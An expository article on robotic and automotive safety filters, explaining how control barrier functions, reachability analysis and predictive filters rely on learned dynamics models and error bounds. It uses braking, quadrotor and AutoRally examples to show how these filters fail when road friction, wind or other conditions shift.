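# Documented failures of learned-model safety filters under distribution shift

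## What a safety filter does and how a learned model can mislead it

A safety filter is a component in the control system of a robot, aircraft or car. It checks each proposed action against a model of how the machine moves, and replaces the action if the model predicts a violation such as a collision or a fall. Engineers add filters because the main controller, which might be a neural network trained by trial and error or a tired driver, is often hard to trust on its own. The filter leaves most of the controller's actions unchanged and intervenes near danger.

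Engineers can derive the filter's model from physics and measure its constants, or they can fit it to recorded data. Fitting is attractive because tyres, propeller wash and worn joints are hard to capture in equations. A fitted model is usually accurate where data were plentiful but may be badly wrong elsewhere. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in which the machine operates. It is a particular problem for a safety filter because the filter is there to catch other components' mistakes, and usually no later component catches the filter's own.

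### The loop

A machine with a safety filter runs in a loop. The task controller, which may be a program or a person, takes in the present state, such as position, speed and heading, and proposes an action. The filter uses its model to predict the result. If the result is acceptable, the filter passes the action unchanged to the motors or brakes. If not, it alters the action or hands over to a backup controller designed only to keep the machine safe, for example by full braking in a car or perhaps full thrust in a drone close to the floor. The loop then repeats with the new state. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) runs its loop 100 times a second on a 38-gram drone.

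An action that breaks no rule now can still lead to states from which failure is unavoidable, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out, so a filter must check for more than immediate violations. A car moving at 20 m/s toward a wall ten metres away has not hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. Filters therefore work with a safe set, which contains only the violation-free states from which, according to the model, the backup controller can avoid every future violation.

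*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions under which this arrangement keeps the machine safe indefinitely. The machine must start inside a set of states that the backup controller can keep it in, and the filter must reject every proposed action that fails its check. This result assumes the model is correct.

Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, use "backup" only for a manoeuvre proven to bring the machine to a set of states where it can remain for ever. They use "fallback" for any candidate manoeuvre that a filter simulates a short time ahead to check for constraint violations. The filter then chooses among the candidates that pass. A fallback that passes may still lead to an unsafe state soon after the simulated period ends. Both the proof and the simulation use the model.

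### Three designs and what each needs from the model

A control barrier function is a function h of the state x that is non-negative inside the safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition in its now standard form. At every state there must be some available action u for which

∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The dynamics f give the state's rate of change for a given state and action, so the left-hand side is how fast h rises or falls. The function α increases and equals zero at zero, so the condition allows h to drop quickly deep inside the safe set but does not allow h to drop at the boundary, where h = 0. Among the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the task controller proposed. For a large class of machines, finding that action is a small optimisation problem that a computer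 can solve in real time.

At run time, this design needs only the present rate of change from the model. The designer has already accounted for future states when choosing h. One method in Ames and colleagues is to simulate a backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking, from each state and set h to the smallest margin during the manoeuvre.

Suppose now that the filter holds a learned model f̂ and the real dynamics are f̂ + e. The true rate of change of h then contains an extra term, ∇h · e, which the filter cannot compute. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) draws the consequence: nobody can verify from the model alone whether a given action satisfies the condition. *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Dynamic Robotics* (2020) adds that enforcing the condition on the wrong model anyway leads to violations of the constraint. The usual repair is an error bound,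 the largest gap between model and reality against which the guarantee holds. If the size of e never exceeds E, the filter can demand

∇h(x) · f̂(x, u) − ‖∇h(x)‖ E ≥ −α(h(x)),

which leaves room for the worst error in the worst direction. Pan and colleagues use a version of this, with a bound that they re-estimate in flight.

The reachability value function does the looking ahead explicitly. Let l(x) be the margin to failure, for instance the distance to the nearest obstacle. Then

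V(x) = the maximum, over all control signals, of the minimum of l(x(t)) over all future times t.

V(x) is the smallest margin from failure that the system will have from state x onward under the best possible control. The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero. In the simplest filter, the task controller operates without restriction while V is positive, and the backup controller takes over when V reaches zero.

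This requires far more of the model, which must accurately predict long stretches of motion from every state that matters. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) assume that an adversary chooses the model error at each instant, anywhere within the error bound, to drive the system towards failure. V is then the best margin the controller can secure against that adversary. A wide bound shrinks the safe set and can leave the machine unable to do its work, but the guarantee fails if the bound is too tight. Fisac et al. also prove that it is enough for the bound to hold everywhere on one surface of constant, non-negative V that encloses the present state, since the system would have to cross that surface to reach failure.

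Solving for V on a grid becomes impractical beyond a handful of state variables, so engineers often train a neural network to approximate it, sometimes from simulated trial and error alone. A filter trained this way uses no equation of motion at run time, but its V still reflects the simulator's assumptions.

A predictive filter postpones the work until the moment of decision. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have it search at every step for a complete backup plan. With p the proposed action, the filter chooses actions u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ to

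minimise ‖p − u₀‖ subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f̂(xᵢ, uᵢ), every xᵢ within the constraints, and xₙ in a terminal safe set.

The terminal set is a region where a simple controller, such as one that keeps the machine still, is already known to be safe. If a plan exists that starts with the proposed action p, the filter allows p. If the only available plan starts with a different action, the machine takes that action instead. If the search finds no plan, the machine follows the rest of the plan it found one step earlier, which by assumption still leads to safety.

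The forecast now runs over n steps, and small errors accumulate along it. Wabersich and Zeilinger compensate by tightening the constraints more at each later step. In their simulated pendulum, with a plan of 20 steps, their formula removes about 38 per cent of the allowed range by the last step, even though the error bound is modest. They also add a constraint that keeps the whole plan in regions where the model is confident. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that minor deviations from the model assumptions can still make such a filter fail, and they supply a softened planning problem that always has a solution and steers the system back.

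All three designs depend on the error bound, which commonly comes from data too. Fisac and colleagues derive theirs from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a variance at every point. Another source is conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set an error threshold that new errors exceed no more often than a chosen rate. This guarantee holds only if new data resemble the old. Pan and colleagues point out that this assumption is too strong for a flying robot, because measurements taken in sequence depend on one another and the unmodelled forces change over time, so they give recent errors more weight. A shift can therefore make both the model and its error bound wrong.

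### A car that learned the wrong friction

Braking is a simple worked example. *Road User Position Prediction in Urban Environments via Locally Weighted Learning* (2022) uses the standard friction model, ma = −μmg, for a car braking as hard as its tyres allow on a level road, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s². The mass cancels, so the car slows at μg and stops from speed v in time v/(μg) and distance v²/(2μg).

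Suppose a car's filter has learned μ = 0.9 from driving on dry asphalt. It leaves the task controller alone until the last moment at which full braking still avoids the obstacle ahead. At 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, that moment comes at a distance of

20² / (2 × 0.9 × 9.81) = 400 / 17.66 = 22.7 m.

The required stopping distance is the same for all three filter designs. If d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed, the natural barrier function is h = d − v²/(2 × 0.9 × g), and the reachability value function is the same expression. A predictive filter with a long enough horizon finds a plan that stops short of the obstacle exactly when d is at least 22.7 m.

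Now the road is wet or worn and μ is 0.5. The filter triggers at 22.7 m as before, the brakes go on fully, and the car slows at 4.9 m/s² where the model predicts 8.8. After 22.7 m the square of its speed is

400 − 2 × 0.5 × 9.81 × 22.65 = 400 − 222 = 178,

and it hits the obstacle at the square root of 178, about 13.3 m/s or 48 km/h. To stop, it would have needed 40.8 m. The general formula is v√(1 − μ_true/μ_learned), which here means two thirds of the initial speed, whatever that speed was.

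Production-style emergency brakes wait until the last moment to keep false alarms down. In *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues (2025) simulated automatic brakes in 925 reconstructed German crashes. Their brake triggers only when the distance to the predicted crash equals the stopping distance. The full brake assumes 9 m/s², which corresponds to a friction of about 0.92. They define seven causes for crashes that the brake fails to prevent. One is low and unknown friction, which makes the computed trigger point wrong in the way shown above.

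An error bound would help our car, if it were wide enough. Let the filter plan for a lower friction than the 0.9 it learned, while the road still offers 0.5:

| Lowest friction the filter allows for | Braking starts at | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 22.7 m | 13.3 m/s |
| 0.8 | 25.5 m | 12.2 m/s |
| 0.7 | 29.1 m | 10.7 m/s |
| 0.6 | 34.0 m | 8.2 m/s |
| 0.5 | 40.8 m | 0 |

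The values in the last column fall slowly at first, then sharply. A bound that covers three quarters of the gap still allows a collision at 8 m/s, about 29 km/h. The bound that prevents the collision adds 18 m of extra distance on every dry road, where the car will do most of its driving, so engineers are tempted to trim it.

A barrier function with a gentle α adds some safety margin in another way. With α(h) equal to h per second, the filter begins light braking 42.7 m from the obstacle, and a step-by-step calculation of the motion on the slippery road gives an impact at roughly 7.5 m/s. This is an improvement, but its size depends on α, which was chosen for smoothness. Some kind of margin probably also explains a milder result in *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021), where a simulated car received a friction value of 0.6 from an out-of-date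 map while the road offered 0.4. The car braked later than it should have but still avoided the collision. A car braking exactly at its computed limit would have reached the obstacle at 58 per cent of its initial speed.

Even if the filter learned the correct friction at 22.7 m, it could not prevent the crash. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* assumes that a barrier function valid for the model is also valid for the real machine, so that a good enough action always exists and the filter only has to find it. That assumption fails here because the barrier condition calls for 8.8 m/s² of braking and the tyres can deliver only 4.9 m/s². As a result, h falls at 8.9 m/s, although the model predicts no change.

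No single direction of error is always safe. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a car that follows another and computes the safe gap as its own stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance. A data-driven model estimates the leader's friction. If that estimate is too low, the filter overestimates the leader's braking distance and allows too small a gap. For the following car's own tyres, the dangerous error is a friction estimate that is too high, even though both cars may be on the same road.

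### What can change, and what distance from the data can reveal

The obvious defence is to have the machine measure how far its current state and action are from those in the training data, and rely less on the learned model when the distance is large. Engineers estimate this epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of data, using methods such as the variance of a statistical model or the disagreement among several networks trained on the same data. Whether the estimate gives any warning depends on what has changed.

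Sometimes the system enters states that are absent from the data, as when a car travels at 30 m/s but its model was trained only on speeds up to 15 m/s. Distance from the data is a suitable way to detect this. A filter can measure it as easily for a planned state as for the present one, so it can detect the problem before any harm occurs. Wabersich and Zeilinger's confidence constraint does this for the entire backup plan, which matters because a warning is of little use once every way out leads through unfamiliar states.

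In other cases, such as a slippery road, a new wind, a heavier payload, a worn joint or a weak battery, the same state and action now give a different result. Measuring distance from the training data doesn't detect this change. Our car's training set contains plenty of examples of 20 m/s with the brakes fully on, so the present situation is close to the data. Fisac and colleagues describe the same problem in their Gaussian process. Until someone refits its settings, its variance depends only on where the measurements were taken, so a surprising measurement shifts the predicted mean but leaves the variance as small as before. Online validation does reveal the change, by comparing the observed motion with the prediction and its error bound, but it needs at least a little motion under the new conditions. A drone that drifts off course in mid-air has room to detect the error and retreat, whereas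 the car gets its first informative measurement once it is braking at its limit, 18 m too late. Gentle braking on the way there would have revealed little, since both surfaces can supply a mild deceleration.

Which of these two situations applies depends partly on what the designer includes in the state. If the state includes a camera's view of a wet road, or the outside temperature, the slippery road becomes an unfamiliar state and its distance from the data may flag it. This is hard to do for friction. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023) notes that no cheap sensor measures the coefficient directly, and that it varies with the tyre, with wear, and from patch to patch of water or black ice. The approach has another drawback when the state comes from a latent world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short vector and predicts how that vector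 changes, because the measure of distance then depends on what the compression kept.

Other agents may also behave differently from those in the data. Pedestrians in one city may cross where those in another wait, and drivers may respond to a robotic car in ways they never did to a human-driven one. This needs separate treatment from other changes in the results of an action because the physical error bound doesn't help. Tyre forces have measurable limits, but a person might do so many things next that a filter guarding against all of them would hardly let the robot move. Distance from the data gives only partial warning, since it can flag a cyclist who is already riding strangely but not one who has ridden normally for ten seconds and is about to swerve. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes filters that adjust the conditions they cover as the robot's uncertainty about a person grows or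 shrinks. Its own filter, built to assist human racing drivers, does not model the driver's intentions.

### Three questions for sorting cases

The robotics literature contains many accidents and near-accidents involving learned models, and people cite them as evidence for more than they show. We can sort these cases by three criteria: whether the model was learned, whether a filter or constraint relied on it, and whether the system went outside the training data in any of the ways just described. Many published cases meet only two of these criteria.

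The emergency brake of Zimmermann and colleagues is a safety filter, and the roads in some of their crashes differ from the one it assumes, but engineers set its 9 m/s² deceleration by hand. The case shows how a wrong friction value defeats a filter, but it is not evidence about learning. For the question about learning, it also matters whether the dynamics, the barrier or value function, the error bound, or several of these came from data.

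It is not always clear whether a filter or constraint relied on the learned model, because authors use "safe" for very different arrangements. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) distinguish soft constraints, which only reward safer behaviour during training, from hard constraints, which change the action before the machine carries it out, with probabilistic guarantees in between. If a learned controller with no filter crashes in a new wind, the crash involves a learned model and a shift, but it is evidence about controllers rather than filters. Planners are borderline cases, and they count when a constraint inside the plan, such as a minimum distance to people, depends on the learned prediction.

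Some tests advertised as robustness checks never take the filter outside its training data. *V-OCBF* (2025) tests a filter built on learned dynamics by adding zero-mean random noise to its chosen actions, at up to 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the possible control action, with 500 trials per noise level. The safety rate drops only mildly. This is fair evidence about small random errors, but such noise pushes both ways and largely averages out over a manoeuvre, whereas a slippery road reduces braking at every instant.

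Even when all three answers are yes, a wrong prediction, a poor controller and a failed filter are different things. Our car's model is wrong by 3.9 m/s² along the whole length of the wet road, but this causes no harm until an obstacle appears. If the task controller then drives straight at the obstacle, it is a poor controller, but the filter is there to handle poor controllers and has worked if it stops the car in time. The filter fails only when it passes an action that leads to a violation, or when it steps in and its backup manoeuvre does not work. It can fail even with a perfect model, and *Physical AI* (2026) lists what else it needs, namely fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, feasible corrective actions, and a fallback for when the optimisation finds no solution. To tell after a crash whether the model, the controller or the filter went wrong, an investigator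 needs the predicted motion, the proposed action and the moment of intervention, but published accounts often give only the outcome.

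## First flight tests of filters with learned error bounds, 2011–2018

Several of the earliest flights that combined learning with safety constraints took place in Claire Tomlin's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers flew quadrotors, small helicopters with four propellers, and the main danger was hitting the floor. At first they used learning only to make the drone fly better and did not let learning affect the safety constraints. Later they used it to set the error bound.

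### Two models in one controller

Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, describe a controller that plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and plans again, as all model predictive control does. Theirs plans with two models at once. The drone's next state is

next state = Ax + Bu + g(x, u),

where x is the present state, u is the action, A and B are matrices of constants, and g is everything the linear part misses. The nominal model keeps the linear part and treats g as an unknown push from somewhere in a fixed set W. The learned model replaces g with an estimate that the controller updates in flight.

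At every step, the controller searches for one sequence of actions, using the learned model to score its performance and the nominal model to check the constraints. For each later step of the plan, it shrinks the permitted region by the largest deviation that disturbances in W could have caused by then. If g stays within W and the first planning problem has a solution, then every later problem has one too and the machine never leaves the permitted region, however inaccurate the learned estimate is.

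The constraints use the nominal model partly because the learned model may turn out not to be better. Aswani and colleagues add another reason. If the proof can assume only that the learned correction lies in some set P, then the worst gap between the learned model and reality is W plus P, compared with W for the nominal model, so constraints based on the learned model would have to be tighter.

In the flight tests, an extended Kalman filter (a standard estimation algorithm, not a safety filter) learned by correcting the coefficients in A and B. The quadrotor settled faster and overshot less than with a purely linear planner, coped with the altered lift close to the ground, and caught ping-pong balls thrown by a person. The researchers then deliberately made the estimator unstable so that it learned wrong coefficients, and the controller still prevented crashes into the ground. *Learning-based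 model predictive control on a quadrotor* (Bouffard, Aswani and Tomlin, 2012) also reports robustness to mis-learning, with the controller running on board the drone.

The sabotaged flights are good evidence that a learned model can go badly wrong without causing a crash if no constraint depends on it. They provide little evidence about distribution shift, because only the estimate was wrong. The air and the drone had not changed, so the real pushes presumably stayed within W. If a new wind had carried them outside W, the proof would no longer have held, even with a perfect estimator. Fisac and colleagues raise this objection to the whole approach, arguing that a model fixed in advance restricts what the machine can explore and at worst fails to keep it safe.

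### From flight data to an error bound

Their own filter therefore learns the bound. It uses a very simple model of vertical flight:

upward acceleration = k·u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(x).

Here u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1, and the researchers measured the constants k and k₀ with the drone on a scale. The state x is the height and vertical speed. The last term, d(x), is the acceleration caused by all the forces the model leaves out. *Provably Correct Learning* (Akametalu, 2017) lists an uncertain payload, the effect of the nearby ground and nonlinearities.

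The drone measures d by subtracting the predicted acceleration from the observed one, which gives values only for states it has visited. A Gaussian process extends them to other states by assuming that similar states have similar values of d. A function k(x, x′), the kernel, expresses the similarity. It is largest when the two states coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. Given measurements d̂ at the visited states X, with noise of variance s², the estimate at any state x has

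mean m(x) = k(x, X) [K + s²I]⁻¹ d̂

variance σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + s²I]⁻¹ k(X, x),

where K contains the kernel values for every pair of visited states. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance equals k(x, x) far from all data and shrinks near them.

The error bound at x is the interval that contains 95 per cent of this distribution, m(x) ± 1.96σ(x). The filter computes this interval at every point of a grid of heights and speeds. It then solves for the reachability value function V, limiting the adversary at each state to forces inside the interval for that state.

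The width of the interval determines how low the drone may fly. Suppose a drone sinking at 2 m/s can brake at 3.9 m/s² with full thrust. With no allowance for error, it needs 0.51 m to stop. If the filter allows for an extra downward pull of 1.5 m/s², the drone must start braking 0.83 m above the floor, and with an allowance of 2 m/s² it must start at 1.05 m. This is a large loss of space in a room 2.8 m high, which is why a tighter bound is worth learning.

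The 95 per cent figure applies to each state separately. The chance that the interval is right at every state along a manoeuvre is generally lower, and the safety guarantee requires it to be right across a whole surface around the drone.

### Checking the bound in flight

Recomputing V can take from seconds to minutes, so the filter needs some protection in the meantime. Fisac and colleagues keep updating the Gaussian process with new measurements while the old safe set is still in use. At each moment they compute λ(x), the probability, given all data so far, that the true d at the present state lies inside the old interval. The task controller stays in charge only while

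V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀,

where λ₀ is a threshold that the designer picks. When either condition fails, the backup controller takes the action that raises V fastest against the worst force in the interval. Control returns to the task controller once both conditions hold again.

Just after a new safe set comes into use, λ is 0.95 everywhere. If later measurements shift the estimated mean by one σ without changing the width, λ drops to 0.83, and after a shift of two σ it is 0.48. A threshold of 0.9 would thus trigger at a shift of about two thirds of a σ, which ordinary noise might cause, while a threshold of 0.5 would not trigger until the estimated force had reached the edge of the interval.

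### A poor pilot and a bound from ten seconds of data

All flights took place in a motion-capture room, with the floor (0 m) and ceiling (2.8 m) as constraints. A separate onboard controller kept the drone level. The task controller was a reinforcement learning program that adjusted its own settings in flight.

In one experiment the learning program began in mid-air with all its settings at zero, so its first action was to let the drone fall. The filter used a hand-set bound of ±1.5 m/s² that was neither learned nor validated. When the drone reached the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and brought it to a hover just above the floor. Control then switched between the filter and the program for a while, which slowed the learning because the program got no useful data about its own commands while the filter was flying. The drone began to climb at about 40 seconds, and by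 60 seconds it was roughly following a path that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The filter kept the drone from crashing despite a very bad task controller, in conditions that the bound covered.

The next experiment tested a learned bound. The drone started with the same ±1.5 m/s² bound and a hand-tuned task controller, and collected ten seconds of data. The filter fitted a Gaussian process to the data, spent about two seconds computing a new safe set, and adopted it at around 12 seconds. This set was too large. Several times soon afterwards, the drone measured forces approaching the edge of the new interval, λ fell, and the backup controller pushed the drone upwards, which kept it away from the floor. A third safe set, computed from 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the second but larger than the first. With this set, the drone resumed its path, and low confidence caused no further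 interventions.

The distribution shifted even though the air and the drone stayed the same. The first ten seconds of data came from inside the cautious original safe set, and the new bound then let the drone go lower, into states where it had little or no data. A Gaussian process should be uncertain in such states, and a wide interval there would have kept the safe set small. The model was probably overconfident because its kernel settings, which determine how quickly the variance grows with distance from the data, came from a fit to the same ten seconds.

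This case meets the three criteria from the previous section because the filter relied on a learned error bound that was wrong outside its data. It is a near miss, though. Fisac and colleagues did not repeat the flight without validation, so we don't know whether the oversized safe set would have led to a crash. They judged that set too large by comparing it with the final set the same method computed later, after more data. The drone's whole path happened to lie inside the final set, including the part it flew before that set was computed.

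### The fan

For the last experiment, the researchers switched to a lighter quadrotor that was more sensitive to wind. They gave the filter a bound of ±2 m/s², more than wide enough to cover the model's errors in still air, and turned off the recomputation of the safe set. The drone followed a slow up-and-down wave. At about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the floor, aimed sideways and slightly upward at the drone, so its effect grew as the drone descended. The onboard controllers had to work harder to keep the drone level and in position, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include.

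The drone flew this test with and without validation. Without validation, it descended into the airflow and struck the ground repeatedly, then did so again when its path next led there. With validation, λ dropped as the drone neared the disturbed region, the backup controller took over, and the drone stayed out of the region for the rest of the flight.

In the fan test, the safety filter failed to prevent collisions in a new wind. People had set its error bound by hand, at ±2 m/s², around a model whose constants were measured with a scale. The learned parts were the task controller and, in the successful flight, the running estimate of the force that validation relied on. The crashes therefore show what happens to any filter of this kind when the real force leaves the error bound, whether people set the bound or it was learned. The flight with validation is evidence in favour of learning,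 because data gathered during the flight exposed an error in a human assumption.

A bound learned in still air would probably have done no better against the fan, because learning is meant to make the bound tighter than a cautious guess, and the cautious guess was already too tight. This is an inference, since the researchers did not test a learned bound in a new wind.

*Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt, 2017) used the same kind of interval in a control barrier function, replacing the fixed error allowance E with a multiple of σ(x), and tested it in simulation. The simulated drone weighed 1.4 times what its model assumed and flew in a constant wind equal to a tenth of gravity. It started with a small safe region and enlarged it as data came in, never leaving the region it had certified. At the centre of the region, the permitted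 vertical speed rose from about 0.4 to 1.3 m/s. The model errors were large, but they were present from the start and did not change. The simulation shows that a filter can correct a wrong starting model, but it too left untested the harder problem of detecting when a learned model has gone out of date.

### What validation needs in order to work

The local rule that saved the drone from the fan concerns only the force at the drone's present state and gives no assurance about the air half a metre below. Fisac and colleagues prove that, with probability at least λ(x), the backup action will not reduce V at that moment. They also derive a global rule, which intervenes when it becomes too unlikely that the bound holds everywhere on some protective surface around the drone. This requires a joint probability over many states. The numerical methods available to them could handle about 25 states,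 too few for a useful estimate over all the surfaces at once, and even a simplified version was too slow for some onboard computers. They flew the local rule and describe it as a useful heuristic.

A local rule helps only if validation detects the error early enough. Suppose the drone is again sinking at 2 m/s and its filter allows for a downward pull of 2 m/s², but the real pull is 3 m/s². Full thrust then slows the descent at only 0.9 m/s², so the drone needs 2.2 m to stop. The filter normally intervenes at 1.05 m, which is too late, and the drone hits the floor at about 1.5 m/s. To prevent this, validation would have to detect the error more than a metre higher. If the pull were above 3.9 m/s² throughout the room, no warning would be early enough, because the drone could not stop sinking even at full thrust.

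The fan was a favourable case because its effect grew stronger towards the floor. The drone could meet a mild discrepancy while it still had height to spare, and retreating would take it into calmer air. A sudden gust at the lowest point of the path would have given no such warning, and neither did the slippery road in the braking example.

The theory does include a minimum warning time. If the force is currently a distance δ inside the edge of its interval, it will stay inside for at least

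δ / ((L_d + L_D) · C),

where L_d and L_D limit how quickly the force and the interval vary from one state to another, and C limits how quickly the state changes. This assumes that the force depends on the state alone. Switching on a fan violates the assumption, since the force at a given height is suddenly different although the drone has hardly moved. Old measurements from the same height then also pull the estimate back towards calm air. For slow changes, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as another input to the Gaussian process, so that older data count for less. An abrupt change remains a matter of having enough room to notice it.

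### Faster updates and the cost of retreating

The retreat in the fan test worked, but the drone lost the use of part of the room for the rest of the flight. With a corrected model, it might have been able to fly there safely. Herbert, Choi and colleagues, again including Tomlin, call this reactive contraction of the safe set overly conservative in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021). They keep it as a stopgap and concentrate on computing a proper new safe set quickly. Their method starts from the old value function, solves the problem on a coarse grid before refining it, and splits a large system into smaller ones where the equations allow.

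They tested this only in simulation, but the simulation included a combination that the flights did not. A simulated drone learned its error bound in calm conditions, using 99.7 per cent intervals, and then met a wind averaging 3 m/s² at the lowest point of its path. The measured force fell outside the learned bound. The drone withdrew to a smaller safe set, gathered data, and computed a new safe set in 0.71 seconds, compared with 2.43 seconds using the original method. The faster computation made little visible difference to the flight, because collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process took most of the waiting time.

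The new analysis then showed that the wind was pushing the drone up, away from the floor, so the retreat had been unnecessary and the drone went back down. This supports the complaint about conservatism, since any force outside the interval triggers the validation rule, including a helpful one. It is weaker evidence about the original fan, which Herbert and colleagues modeled as a purely vertical push. The real fan also pointed slightly upward, but the real drone hit the floor because of its efforts to hold itself steady in a side wind, so a drone that treated the upward tilt as helpful would have crashed.

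Measurement noise also occasionally triggered the contraction before there was any wind. For a fuller drone model with ten state variables, the update took 206.6 seconds on average, and the drone had to stay within the contracted set until it finished. For one four-variable part of that model, the older method needed over an hour and a half for a computation the new one finished in 42 seconds.

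## Learned car models on changed road surfaces, 2016–2026

A car on a slippery road loses tire grip that its model relies on, whereas the fan in the Berkeley laboratory added a force that the drone's model left out. From 2016 onwards, researchers tested learned models of tire grip on cars ranging from toy-sized racers to a full-size Lexus. Most of these cars had no separate safety filter, and their planners used the learned model to predict and avoid danger. The results are therefore direct evidence about such predictions but only indirect evidence about filters.

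### How tyre force saturates

A tyre pushes a car sideways when it points slightly away from its direction of travel. The angle between the two is the slip angle, α. At small angles the force grows almost in proportion to α. As α increases, more of the rubber touching the road slides, as *Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026) describes, and the force levels off. Engineers call this saturation. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, use a common formula for it, a simplified version of the Pacejka tyre model:

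F = D sin(C arctan(Bα)).

D is the largest force the tyre can produce, roughly the friction coefficient times the load on the tyre, and B and C set the shape of the curve. With illustrative values of B = 10 per radian and C = 1.5, the tyre gives 48 per cent of its peak force at 2 degrees, 79 per cent at 4 degrees and 99 per cent at 8 degrees. A straight line fitted at 2 degrees would predict 193 per cent at 8 degrees. A neural network may extrapolate differently, but data from gentle driving hardly determine the peak force, because at small angles the force depends almost entirely on the product BCD.

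Friction limits cornering speed. Taking a bend of radius r at speed v requires a sideways acceleration of v²/r, and the tyres can supply at most μg, so the highest possible speed is √(μgr). On a 12 m bend, this is 11.4 m/s when μ is 1.1 and 7.7 m/s when μ is 0.5. As in the braking example, the car gets little evidence of the difference in friction until it is close to the limit.

Planners that optimize for speed tend to push the car toward the limit of tire grip. In *Vehicle Drift Emergence*, a car races repeatedly on a low-friction surface, and as its performance improves, it shifts from ordinary cornering to a sustained slide.

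### AutoRally, a planner with safety among its costs

Testing cars at their handling limits breaks them. In *AutoRally*, Goldfain, Drews and colleagues (2018) estimated that a full-size research vehicle costs up to $1 million, and they instead built a one-fifth-scale truck at Georgia Tech. The truck is about a metre long, weighs almost 22 kg and can reach 90 km/h. Its computer sits in an aluminium box designed to survive a 10 g impact from any angle, and the plate under the satellite antenna is meant to break before the antenna does.

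The truck drives with model predictive path integral control, a form of model predictive control that works by sampling. The planner takes its previous plan, adds random noise to produce many variants, and predicts the motion for each with the dynamics model. It gives every variant a cost S and averages the variants with weights proportional to

exp(−(S − S_min)/λ),

where S_min is the lowest cost and λ sets how strongly the average favours cheap variants. On AutoRally this takes six million predictions a second, so the learned model has to be small. It is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units.

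Safety enters through the cost. Tsuchiya, Balch and colleagues (2024), in *Online Adaptation of Learned Vehicle Dynamics Model with Meta-Learning Approach*, use the same kind of planner on a one-tenth-scale car, and their cost for each predicted step is

600 T + 25 (v − 3.2)².

T rises from 0 on the intended path to 1 well off it, and v is the speed in m/s. The penalty per step is 256 for standing still and 600 for being fully off the path, so stopping brings a smaller penalty than leaving the course. But the off-path penalty applies only to departures that the model predicts. If the model overestimates grip, T stays at 0 along the predicted path while the real car slides outwards.

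### Forgetting how to turn

A car's grip, weight distribution and steering all change with use, so a fixed model goes out of date. The simplest remedy is to keep training the network on the last 10 to 20 seconds of driving. Williams, Goldfain and colleagues (2019) tested this method on AutoRally data in *Locally Weighted Regression Pseudo-Rehearsal for Online Learning of Vehicle Dynamics*. They found that it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns from new data. Each weight affects predictions for many states, so an adjustment that suits the current driving may make predictions worse for manoeuvres the car has not performed lately. In their example, long stretches of steady motorway driving can erase what the network learned about sharp turns.

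Their remedy is a form of pseudo-rehearsal, which adds synthetic examples of old manoeuvres to the training data. The examples have to reflect the current road surface, because the old outputs may no longer be correct. The inputs come from a statistical summary of the original training data, and the outputs come from a second model made up of 5,645 small linear models. New data change only the linear models near the current state, so the second model forgets very little. It needs about 50 times as much computation per prediction as the network, so it is too slow for planning but fast enough to generate examples.

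A further rule stops large errors on new data from swamping the old manoeuvres. Let G_new be the gradient of the error on recent data and G_old the gradient on the made-up examples. The update follows a·G_new + G_old, where a is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which

(a·G_new + G_old) · G_old ≥ 0.

If G_old is (1, 0) and G_new is (−4, 3), then a is one quarter and the combined gradient is (0, 0.75). The network learns the part of the new data that does not conflict with the old manoeuvres.

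The table gives the mean squared prediction error, averaged over roll rate, two accelerations and heading acceleration.

| Test by Williams and colleagues | Fixed model | Naive updating | Pseudo-rehearsal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 slow clockwise laps, updating throughout | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Anticlockwise laps, updating switched off | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Muddy track, human driver | 2.11 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
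| Full day of autonomous driving | 3.18 | 2.10 | 2.11 |
| Simulation, model in control | 1.84 | 2.49 | 0.65 |

After 27 minutes of clockwise laps, the two updating methods had the same live error. Only the anticlockwise laps showed that naive updating had made the network worse than it was before the updates. An engineer monitoring only the live error would not have detected this.

In the simulation, the updated model was also used to plan the driving. Each method was tested in five trials of ten laps, with a target speed of 8 m/s and a slip-angle limit of 13 degrees. The car completed every lap with both the fixed model and pseudo-rehearsal, averaging 34.8 and 32.0 seconds per lap, respectively. With naive updating, it consistently failed after one lap, typically by taking a turn too fast and rolling over.

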